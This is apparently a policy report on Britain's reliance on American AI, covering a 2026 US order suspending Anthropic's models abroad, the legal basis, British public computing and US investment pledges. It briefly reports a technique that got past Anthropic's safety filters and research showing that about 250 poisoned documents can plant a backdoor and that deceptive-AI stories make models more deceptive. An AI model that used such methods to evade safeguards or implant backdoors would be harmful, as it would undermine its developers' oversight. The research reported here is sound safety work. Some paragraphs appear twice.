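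On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

### The terms of the return

Some early reports said that Fable 5 had come back with nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology news site, reported that this had happened on 18 June, then published a correction. Anthropic's announcement mentions no such checks and says that the model would be available "to users globally".

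Anthropic changed the filtering by training a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so customers everywhere regained access to a slightly more restrictive product.

Anthropic also promised the American government that it would give official testers early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, share what it learns about ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power for government research. 9to5Mac reported that Lutnick mentioned similar commitments in the withdrawal letter, including cooperation on the protocols for future releases. British users were again on equal terms with American ones, but Washington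 had gained a larger role in deciding how the next model would be released.

Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. After 30 June they no longer needed a licence, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over which partners at home and abroad could have the model. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, did not receive it until September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

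### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. He sent what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern particular buyers, and one covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

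The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get hold of an item. That risk is plausible for a model that is good at hacking, but it doesn't readily explain why a hospital in Denmark should lose access.

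The order could apply inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The rule exists because an engineer who has learned how to make something can go home and make it there.

The rule fits an employee who handles a model's weights much better than a customer who types questions. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that a customer receives only an answer and never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would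 have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

The government's best argument is probably about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can convey much of what makes a model valuable, access looks more like a transfer of technology. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can use it to reconstruct something like the source code. By analogy, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every conversation with Fable 5 an export.

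Rozenshtein, a law professor, adds a middle possibility. Some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology, because the rules cover information necessary to use certain cyberattack tools. To justify cutting off all access on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

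A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never have to rule. Doubts about the order's legality did little to help anyone during the shutdown, because a company that ignores an order it thinks unlawful risks prosecution. A British customer could have benefited from those doubts only if an American judge had suspended the order within days.

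### What Britain asked for, and what it lost

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that Starmer's government spent the weekend pressing the White House to restore British access. The Telegraph quoted a source close to Donald Trump as saying there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restriction for everyone, which they eventually did.

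Miller (2026), in *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy*, reported on 17 June that the British government denied Starmer had sought an exemption. The denial and the reports of lobbying could both be literally true if British officials asked Washington to restore access without asking for special treatment. Ministers may also have asked for an exemption, been refused and preferred not to say so. The reports of lobbying rely heavily on one newspaper's anonymous sources, and the people who issued the denial had a reason to do so. Still, it would be surprising if Downing Street had not raised the matter with Washington at all.

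Starmer was due to meet Trump that week at the G7 summit in Évian, where leaders also met the heads of the AI companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, says they did not discuss the directive and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. The Technology Prosperity Deal didn't help either, because it was "still on ice", according to Key's New Statesman article *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*.

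The Next Web describes hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in Britain whose tools stopped working without warning, but Key says that disruption was minimal because Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days. Key's account is more convincing, because few hospitals put a new model into their systems in three days and most users could go back to Opus 4.8, which had been good enough the week before. The worst affected were probably software companies that had adopted Fable 5 quickly and security teams that were already using Mythos 5 to look for flaws.

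Customers had little chance of compensation. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), which the London law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote two days into the shutdown, warns that most contracts with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulation.

The AI Security Institute almost certainly lost access too, as Holly wrote at the time, though no official account confirms it. The order covered foreign governments, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on the first day. The exemptions of 26 June went to American organisations. By late July the institute was testing leading American models again, alongside its American counterpart.

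This is unlikely to have surprised the British government. Key points out that Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, had predicted in her 2019 doctoral thesis that states would use export controls to restrict AI companies in the name of national security.

### The same order applied to Gemini

If Lutnick had sent Google the same letter with only the model names changed, Google would have faced the same problem with nationality. It would probably have had to replace the named version of Gemini with an older one everywhere. DeepMind's London headquarters would not have helped British customers.

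DeepMind's London staff would also have lost access. The wording covered any foreign person, and most of the staff are presumably neither American citizens nor permanent residents. It also covered any destination outside the United States, so it would have applied even to an American researcher in King's Cross. DeepMind Technologies Limited is itself a foreign person, because its founders incorporated it in Britain.

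Anthropic's experience supports this reading. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, Anthropic said that the directive covered its own foreign employees. Lutnick did not exempt them until two weeks later. Anthropic hasn't said how many people this affected or what they did in the meantime. As Rozenshtein warned at the time, some may have been the researchers the company most needed to fix the fault that had upset the government.

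It is uncertain how much work in London a similar order would stop. The June letter named finished models, so most of DeepMind's research could presumably continue. Staff could also keep designing the next Gemini, though less easily without the best current one to help them. Google could give the affected work to people in California, and that arrangement might become permanent.

Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, is Turkish and moved to California only recently. His immigration status isn't public, but if he had neither US citizenship nor permanent residence, an order without exemptions would have barred him from using his own model. Such a rule would surely not have lasted long.

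The legal doubts about remote access would also have been less useful to these researchers than to ordinary customers. A court might well decide that chatting with Gemini is not an export but that sending its weights to London is. The researchers would then have had the weakest case for regaining access, although they know the model better than anyone else in Britain.

A letter to Google would probably be milder. Officials have had to write an exemption for a developer's staff before, and they could include one from the start. They would need to word it carefully, because other Alphabet companies employ DeepMind's staff, and an exemption for "Google's employees" might not clearly cover someone on a British subsidiary's payroll. Google also has a better relationship with the administration than Anthropic does. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance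 or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it months before the June order. In mid-June the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models.

Even a generous exemption for staff would not help the British government. Hundreds of British researchers might be using Gemini in King's Cross while officials in Whitehall had no right to use it. Any researcher who gave them access would risk breaking American law and losing their job.

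Britain has defied an American order of this kind before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. British ministers ordered the engineering firm John Brown to deliver its turbines anyway, and it did. The administration penalised the firm but dropped the policy within months. The turbines were already in Scotland and needed nothing more from the United States before they could be shipped, whereas Gemini would stop working in London as soon as Google withdrew the staff's access.

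### Whether it was a kill switch

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. He thinks it may have been a legitimate response to a security problem, or a misguided one. Much of the record supports him. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, American customers lost access too, and Anthropic lost sales. The government also had a reason to settle quickly, since a long ban might have made customers everywhere wary of American AI.

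A future shutdown could be harder to end. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. If AI companies learn to do so, perhaps by asking for a passport as banks do, Washington could cut off foreigners while its own citizens and companies kept their access. The domestic pressure that helped to end the June shutdown would then be much weaker. American institutions got Mythos 5 back first, as soon as the government had a list of the ones it trusted.

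The revenue Anthropic would lose from a cutoff is a better protection, but it protects some countries more than others. Anthropic would fight hard to keep all its foreign business, less hard to keep Britain's alone, and less still to keep access for a few British government testers who pay it little or nothing.

A short interruption could also do more harm in future. In June customers had had access to the new model for only three days and could return to its predecessor. Losing a model for three weeks would do much more harm to a bank that had spent a year building its fraud detection around it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the American policy as "flip-flopping", and that uncertainty is itself a burden because firms have to prepare for an interruption whether or not one comes.

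### American practice since June

The Commerce Department isn't known to have sent another letter like it, but such letters are confidential, so a narrower one might not have become public. The US government has mostly got what it wanted by making requests.

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request and called the arrangement a short-term step. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to let the government examine powerful models before anyone else. The scheme is voluntary, and the threshold for inclusion is classified. RUSI observes that the directive, issued ten days after the order, showed companies that Washington could also compel what it had asked them to do voluntarily.

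In September the issue became who could test a model before release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The Financial Times called it the first major model that a developer had withheld from the institute before launch, and said that comparable American organisations had received it. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did because "they're American companies". This was later that month. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

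The White House had reportedly reversed its position by 11 October (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, citing The Telegraph). Narayan's answer to Parliament that month about the institute's testing is consistent with this. The public reports from September name OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. This might mean that Google's ties to London helped, or equally that Google had no model ready for testing in those weeks.

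British customers have had good access to the leading American models since July and could buy them throughout the autumn. But their access has depended on decisions in Washington, which changed twice within a few weeks in September and October.

### A guarantee that would settle the question

The University of Surrey researchers recommend that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts, because neither Google nor Anthropic could keep a promise of access if its own government ordered it to break that promise.

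The United States came close to offering something of the kind in January 2025. In its last days, the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the rule gave preferential treatment to eighteen close allies, including Britain. The Trump administration scrapped it that May, before its main obligations took effect, which shows that a new administration can withdraw a guarantee based on regulations.

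An Act of Congress would be firmer. Britain has a partial precedent in Aukus, its defence pact with Australia and the United States. Congress changed the law in 2023, and in 2024 the State Department let the three countries trade much of their military technology without individual licences. But the department kept a list of technologies that the exemption doesn't cover, and a future administration might put frontier models on a similar list.

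A useful exemption for AI would have to explicitly cover British users and DeepMind's British staff, apply to models that don't exist yet, and hold even when the commerce secretary sends an is-informed letter. It would also have to require notice before restrictions took effect in the cases it left out. Washington has little reason to give up so much discretion unless Britain offers something valuable in return.

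The alternative is to hold a copy of the weights in Britain, on chips that British staff control. An American order couldn't switch off that copy, although the model would be out of date within months. But Google might need the US government's permission to hand over the weights, because they are the part of a model that American export law covers most clearly.

Without either arrangement, the most informative event would be another American restriction on a leading model. If British users and the AI Security Institute kept their access while other foreigners lost it, ministers could reasonably say that the relationship with Washington protects them, which it did not do in June.

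## Isambard-AI and the rest of Britain's public computing

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is the most powerful computer on which the British government could store and run a copy of a model's weights. It has enough memory for the largest open-weight models but is far too small to train a frontier model. The whole machine would need more than seven years to repeat the largest training run for which there is a public estimate.

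### The machine and its users

The University of Bristol keeps Isambard-AI in what look like four large shipping containers in a car park at a science park on the edge of the city. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), a paper by the machine's designers, reports that the university offered in July 2023 to house 3,000 AI chips. The government asked for the largest machine that the site's 5-megawatt power supply could run, and the manufacturers, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia, fitted in 5,448 chips. Each is an Nvidia GH200, which combines an ordinary processor with an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023.

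The government paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. The designers expected electricity and staff to bring the total above £300 million over five or six years. In the university's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the centre, values each chip at about £25,000. At that price, the chips account for about £136 million, or 60% of what the government paid.

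Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that it ranked 11th that November in the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and 15th a year later. The ranking somewhat overstates its standing among AI machines, because AI companies don't enter most of their largest clusters.

Researchers and companies whose applications succeed can use Isambard-AI for free. They receive an allocation of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Newcomers can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a notice from UKRI, the government's research funding agency. The largest grants, in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, run from 200,000 to a million GPU-hours over six months. A million GPU-hours is equivalent to using the whole machine for just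 under eight days. The AI Security Institute and the companies that the Sovereign AI Fund supports have their own reserved shares of computing time.

*Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reports that about three quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research and the rest to companies, and that the machine was more than 90% busy when Olson visited. Some applicants have asked for ten times as much time as was available. Using the whole machine for a single model would therefore displace roughly a thousand projects.

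### What the 21 exaflops measure

The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* advertises over 21 exaflops of AI performance and around 200 petaflops, or 0.2 exaflops, of traditional performance. Both figures describe the same chips, which can do more calculations per second when each number is stored in fewer binary digits, or bits. Climate scientists often need 64-bit numbers, but AI models can work with much less precise ones. The 21 exaflops figure is for 8-bit numbers, at about 4 × 10^15 operations per second per chip.

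The 8-bit figure also relies on a shortcut called sparsity. If half the weights in every small group are zero, the chip can skip those multiplications and finish in half the time. Developers rarely train large models this way. Most comparisons of training runs assume 16-bit numbers and no sparsity, and on that basis an H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, a quarter of the advertised rate. Isambard-AI's peak for training is therefore about 5.4 exaflops.

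Some developers now do much of their training in 8 bits. Without sparsity, this would at best double the speed, to nearly 11 exaflops. The real gain is smaller because some steps still need more than 8 bits.

### How long a frontier run would take

The time that a training run needs is roughly:

time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so 40% is a good result. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024.

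For a run of 10^26 FLOP on all of Isambard-AI:

10^26 ÷ (5,448 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 4.6 × 10^7 seconds

That is about 530 days, or nearly 18 months. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take a little over seven years.

These figures are optimistic. The manufacturers installed 168 of the chips earlier, in a separate container, and leaving them out adds about two weeks to the shorter run. Breakdowns and maintenance would add more time. The formula also leaves out the great deal of computing that developers use on experiments before the final run. Only 8-bit training would shorten the time much, perhaps to about a year for 10^26 FLOP.

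A seven-year training run wouldn't make sense, because better chips and methods would overtake it long before it finished. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, treats one year as the practical limit. In that time, all of Isambard-AI could perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The Biden administration's short-lived export rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so Britain's best public machine couldn't have trained a covered model in a year.

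A single user gets much less. The largest grant, a million GPU-hours, provides about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about seventy such grants.

### The size of the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025, the month Isambard-AI opened. The leading developers don't publish totals for their 2026 models, so any figure is a guess. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take Isambard-AI more than seventy years.

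The real figure could be well below the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each GPT version had been about a hundred times larger than the last until GPT-5 in 2025. Another such step would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, but OpenAI put more effort into later stages instead. Even so, a 2026 model that used no more computing than Grok 4 would need far more than Isambard-AI could provide.

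Power capacity is simpler to compare. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, over 200 times as much as Isambard-AI. Two other American sites can each draw more than 800 megawatts.

Chip counts are harder to compare because newer chips do more work, so analysts convert them into the number of H100s that would match their speed. When Isambard-AI opened with 5,448 chips, the largest site already had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so it has probably passed a million by now. Anthropic can use more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, about forty times as many as Isambard-AI has.

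Britain has sovereign control of about 0.1% of the world's AI computing, according to the Oxford estimate, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using 10% to 15% at the end of 2025.

### Cambridge, Edinburgh and the 2030 machine

The AI Research Resource began with two machines. The smaller was Dawn, in Cambridge, with around 1,000 Intel chips. Its successor, Zenith, opened in June 2026 with chips from another American company, AMD. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) gives the cost as £36 million, and the companies that built Zenith say it is six times as fast as Dawn. The University of Cambridge designed Zenith for scientists who combine AI with simulation. One early project retrains a system that forecasts Arctic sea ice months ahead, which helps ships navigate safely.

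Sunrise, a sister machine for fusion energy research, has 672 of the same AMD chips and an advertised speed of 6.76 exaflops, according to UKAEA's *SUNRISE*. That is about 10^16 operations per second per chip, again roughly four times the chip's speed in ordinary 16-bit training. Sunrise's training speed is therefore about a third of Isambard-AI's.

Edinburgh will get a much bigger machine, for which the government has set aside up to £750 million. EPCC, the supercomputing centre that will run it, expects to name a supplier early in 2027 and open the service in the first quarter of 2028, later than the government's original target of 2027 (EPCC 2026). The centre's director, Mark Parsons, is openly annoyed that UKRI decided to close the current national machine, ARCHER2, more than a year before its replacement arrives.

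The new machine in Edinburgh will have 24 megawatts of power. With as many chips per megawatt as Isambard-AI, it would hold about 26,000 H100s and could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under four months. Newer chips should take less time. But the machine is mainly for scientists who simulate things such as weather and materials, and they have been waiting for it for years.

In June 2026 the government announced another £750 million machine, which will mix several kinds of processor and is due to open by 2030 as part of the AI Research Resource. *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race* (Koopman, 2026) reports that £400 million of the money is for advanced chips, including £150 million for chips that specialise in inference. Buying a mix of chips is a reasonable way to give new chip designers a first customer, but it makes the machine poorly suited to training. A large training run works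 best on thousands of identical chips that constantly exchange results, and inference chips would contribute little to it.

The 2030 machine's price of £750 million is about $1 billion. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which is about $1 billion every nine days.

### The twentyfold target

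DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) sets out the promised twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, from 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025 to 420 by 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion. The starting figure is almost exactly Isambard-AI's advertised speed. If DSIT counted the target in the same way, 420 AI exaflops means about 105 exaflops in 16-bit training, or roughly 106,000 H100s. The real increase would be smaller if officials counted the newest chips' 4-bit speeds, which are higher still.

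Twentyfold growth in five years is about 1.8-fold a year. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, it would grow about 3,000-fold over the same period, widening the gap between the two by a factor of more than 150. In the same document, DSIT expected demand for frontier compute to rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade.

Growth in the computing power used for frontier training may well slow. About a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI suggests that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. A more cautious estimate assumes that frontier training grows only as fast as the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, frontier training would still grow almost a hundredfold in five years, and Britain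 would fall behind by a further factor of five even if it met its target.

The formula gives these times for the whole of each machine, again at 40% utilisation:

| Size of run | Isambard-AI | AI Research Resource in 2030, if on target | A site with a million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 8 weeks | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 18 months | 4 weeks | 3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 7 years | 4½ months | 2 weeks |
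| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 73 years | 4 years | 5 months |

In 2030, then, Britain's pool of public AI computing might repeat the largest known training run of 2025. Better algorithms would make the resulting model much more capable than Grok 4, though other developers would have those algorithms too. The calculation treats the pool as one machine, but it will consist of several sites with different chips, plus some computing that the government rents from cloud companies. Google and OpenAI have both trained models across more than one cluster, so distance alone wouldn't prevent the sites from training a model together. Combining Nvidia chips in Bristol with AMD chips in Cambridge would be much harder.

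The target makes more sense as a response to demand from British scientists, but nobody seems to know how large that demand is. Salmon reports that Technopolis, a consultancy working for the government, estimated total British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, with national facilities meeting around 15% of it. That would be at least 5 billion hours, yet Isambard-AI can supply fewer than 48 million a year. Either one of these figures is badly wrong or they measure different things.

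### What the public machines can do

Public computing of this size is most useful for running models that other people have trained. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each weight takes one byte, a copy needs 2.8 terabytes of fast memory, which requires eight of Isambard-AI's 1,362 nodes (groups of four chips). The whole machine could hold about 170 copies. Each copy can handle dozens of requests at once, so very roughly 10,000 people could get answers at the same time.

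That might be enough for government departments and the most urgent needs of hospitals if the United States cut off its models again. It wouldn't replace commercial AI services for the whole country, and most of the research on the machine would have to stop. But DSIT's published plans allow for something like this, since the department reserves the right to redirect the pool in a security or public health emergency. The Bristol centre is also preparing an inference service, so its staff should have some practice. The models would be somewhat out of date. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber security.

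Isambard-AI also suits research that requires training many smaller models from scratch. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used it to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text where a developer is likely to collect it for training. They found that about 250 malicious documents could install a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in models of widely different sizes, whereas researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. Geodesic Research, another safety group, trained models on invented stories about AI. Stories of deceptive AI made the models more deceptive, while adding only 0.1% of positive material made them much less so. Customers of OpenAI or Google couldn't run either experiment, because they don't control what goes into a model's training.

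Researchers can also use Isambard-AI to train specialised models. UK-LLM, a project at University College London, is building language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, and has used more than half a million GPU-hours. A single run using all of those hours at 40% utilisation would have taken about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly twice what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Medical researchers value the machine because they can train on NHS patients' data without sending it abroad.

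McIntosh-Smith told Olson that "you can still build something that's good enough". He is right for many purposes, though cyber defence is still the main exception. Summarising a bank's internal reports doesn't take a frontier model, and British start-ups such as Cosine are betting that some customers will accept a somewhat weaker model in exchange for control over it.

### American chips on British soil

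All the AI chips in Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith come from American companies. This is a weaker form of dependence than renting a model. If the United States banned exports of AI chips to Britain, Isambard-AI would keep working, and so would any open-weight model on it. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch. A ban could still deprive the operators of spare parts and software fixes, which would matter more as the machine aged.

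The harder problem would be replacing the machine at the end of its life, around 2030 or 2031. Its replacement will probably need American chips too, and the American government could refuse to license their export. The British government has invested in Fractile, a British company that designs AI chips, but Britain would still have to wait a long time before it could train large models without Nvidia or AMD.

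The public machines give Britain fairly secure access to open-weight models for about five years at a time. They also let it build models independently, though only ones far below the frontier.

### The scale that would change this

The same formula can show how large a machine Britain would need. To finish a run in four months at 40% utilisation, it would take the equivalent of:

- about 120,000 H100s for a run the size of Grok 4's
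- about 1.2 million for a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, where the trend points for the end of 2026

At Isambard-AI's prices and power use, the smaller machine would cost about £3 billion in chips and draw about 110 megawatts, while the larger would cost around £30 billion and draw more than a gigawatt. Newer chips should reduce both the cost and the power use, but the amount of computing power required keeps rising. Based on trends in late 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years.

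The smaller machine is affordable for a country of Britain's size. If ministers reserved most of it for training models, British developers could train one perhaps two years behind the leaders without asking anyone's permission, though this wouldn't make Britain a frontier state. The larger machine would let them train frontier models for as long as the government was willing to pay for a replacement every year or two.

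The team behind Isambard-AI in Bristol wants to build a successor in the field opposite and has secured access to ten times as much electrical power, about 50 megawatts. Even with chips no better than today's, that machine could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under two months and repeat Grok 4's in about nine. No minister has yet agreed to fund it. If one does, the important details will be when it opens, whether most of its chips are identical, and whether a single user can have the whole machine for months.

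According to Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, CoreWeave is building in areas the government has chosen for data centres, and BT and Nscale plan to put AI computing into three existing BT sites. Nvidia expects one group of new deployments to reach 65 megawatts in 2027, which is 13 times the power supply of Isambard-AI.

Nscale's data centre at Loughton has been delayed. Nscale had planning permission and an agreed 90-megawatt grid connection, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*. But InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026) reported that the site was still a scaffolding yard in March 2026, and UK Power Networks, which runs the local grid, later told Nscale that it couldn't supply the power until the early 2030s.

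## American investment pledges and who controls the data centres

In September 2025 American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, nearly 140 times what the government had paid for Isambard-AI. The largest machine they promised, at Loughton in Essex, would have trained models about ten times as fast as Isambard-AI. By December 2026 the site had no electricity and its main customer had pulled out. Other projects went ahead and are increasing computing capacity in Britain, but companies decide who may use it, and most of those companies are subject to American law.

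### What the companies promised

The companies timed their announcements for Donald Trump's state visit. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the £31 billion came from Microsoft. These were the main pledges, as the companies described them:

| Company | Amount | Period | What it was for | How much was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $30bn (£22bn) | 2025–2028 | Half for data centres and chips, half for running costs | Unclear, as an earlier pledge ran to 2026 |
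| Google | £5bn | Two years | A data centre, engineering and research, including DeepMind's | Part, as the data centre was almost finished |
| Nvidia and partners | Up to £11bn | To the end of 2026 | Up to 120,000 chips in other companies' data centres | Overlaps with other pledges |
| Nvidia | £2bn | Not given | Investment in British start-ups | Apparently all |
| CoreWeave | £2.5bn | Not given | Data centres and chips, partly in Scotland | £1.5bn |
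| Salesforce | $6bn | To 2030 | Its British business and AI research | $2bn |
| OpenAI (Stargate UK) | None | From early 2026 | Possible use of 8,000 chips, later 31,000 | All, but it was only an option |

Adding up the pledges in the table would count some money twice, because the Loughton site appears in at least three plans. Computer Weekly reported that Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out the chips in them, had bought the site by January 2025, when it announced $2.5 billion of investment in Britain over three years. Microsoft then included a Loughton supercomputer in its own pledge. Nvidia presumably counted that supercomputer's chips among its 120,000, though much of this "investment" would be sales for Nvidia.

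Microsoft counted its $30 billion from the start of 2025, more than eight months before the announcement. It had also promised £2.5 billion in 2023 for British data centres and more than 20,000 AI chips. The running costs Microsoft counts include skills training, which may be useful but doesn't add computing capacity.

OpenAI made the smallest commitment. It said it would "explore offtake" of the chips, meaning it would consider renting them from Nscale.

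In June 2026 AMD and Nebius announced further investments in Britain. AMD is the American chipmaker that supplies the public machine in Cambridge. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, already had a site in Surrey with about 4,000 Nvidia chips.

### What they had delivered by December 2026

Google opened its data centre in Hertfordshire the same week it made its pledge. Microsoft has said its sites in Acton, west London, and Newport, south Wales, are nearly complete. According to Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, CoreWeave is building in areas the government has chosen for data centres, and BT and Nscale plan to put AI computing into three existing BT sites. Nvidia expects one group of new deployments to reach 65 megawatts in 2027, 13 times the power supply of Isambard-AI.

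Nscale's planned data centre at Loughton had planning permission and an agreed 90-megawatt grid connection, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*. But in March 2026 the site was still a scaffolding yard, as InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026) reported. UK Power Networks, which runs the local grid, told Nscale that it couldn't supply the power until the early 2030s. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, cited a BBC report in October that Microsoft had ended its involvement. Nscale says it still intends to build there and is looking for other sources of power.

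Britain lost a machine of real size. Microsoft had promised more than 23,000 Nvidia chips, of a type roughly two and a half times as fast in training as an H100. At 40% utilisation they could have repeated the training of Grok 4 in a little over eight months. (Microsoft would more likely have used them to answer its customers' requests.)

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identifies the regulatory complaint as the copyright rules on using other people's work to train AI. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing. Britain's high electricity prices were already well known in September 2025, so the company's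 finances had probably changed more than British conditions had.

Loughton and the first stage of Stargate UK account for about 31,000 missing chips. If Nvidia included both in its figure of 120,000 chips, that is about a quarter of the total. There seems to be no public count of how many of the rest are running.

Nscale has found more business abroad. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* describes a site in Texas, where Nscale plans to install 104,000 chips for Microsoft from late 2027, and projects in Norway, Portugal and Iceland. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has contracts worth $103.4 billion with Microsoft and Anthropic but still lacks financing for the $44.6 billion Anthropic project. Nscale will therefore build wherever it can get power soonest.

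### Electricity and the grid

British industry has recently paid roughly four times as much for electricity as American industry, according to the government's price comparisons. A 90-megawatt data centre running at full power uses about 790 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra penny per kilowatt-hour adds nearly £8 million to its annual bill. If the gap with Texas is 15 pence, electricity for a site like Loughton would cost almost £120 million a year more, a large sum for a £2 billion project, though large users can often negotiate below-average prices.

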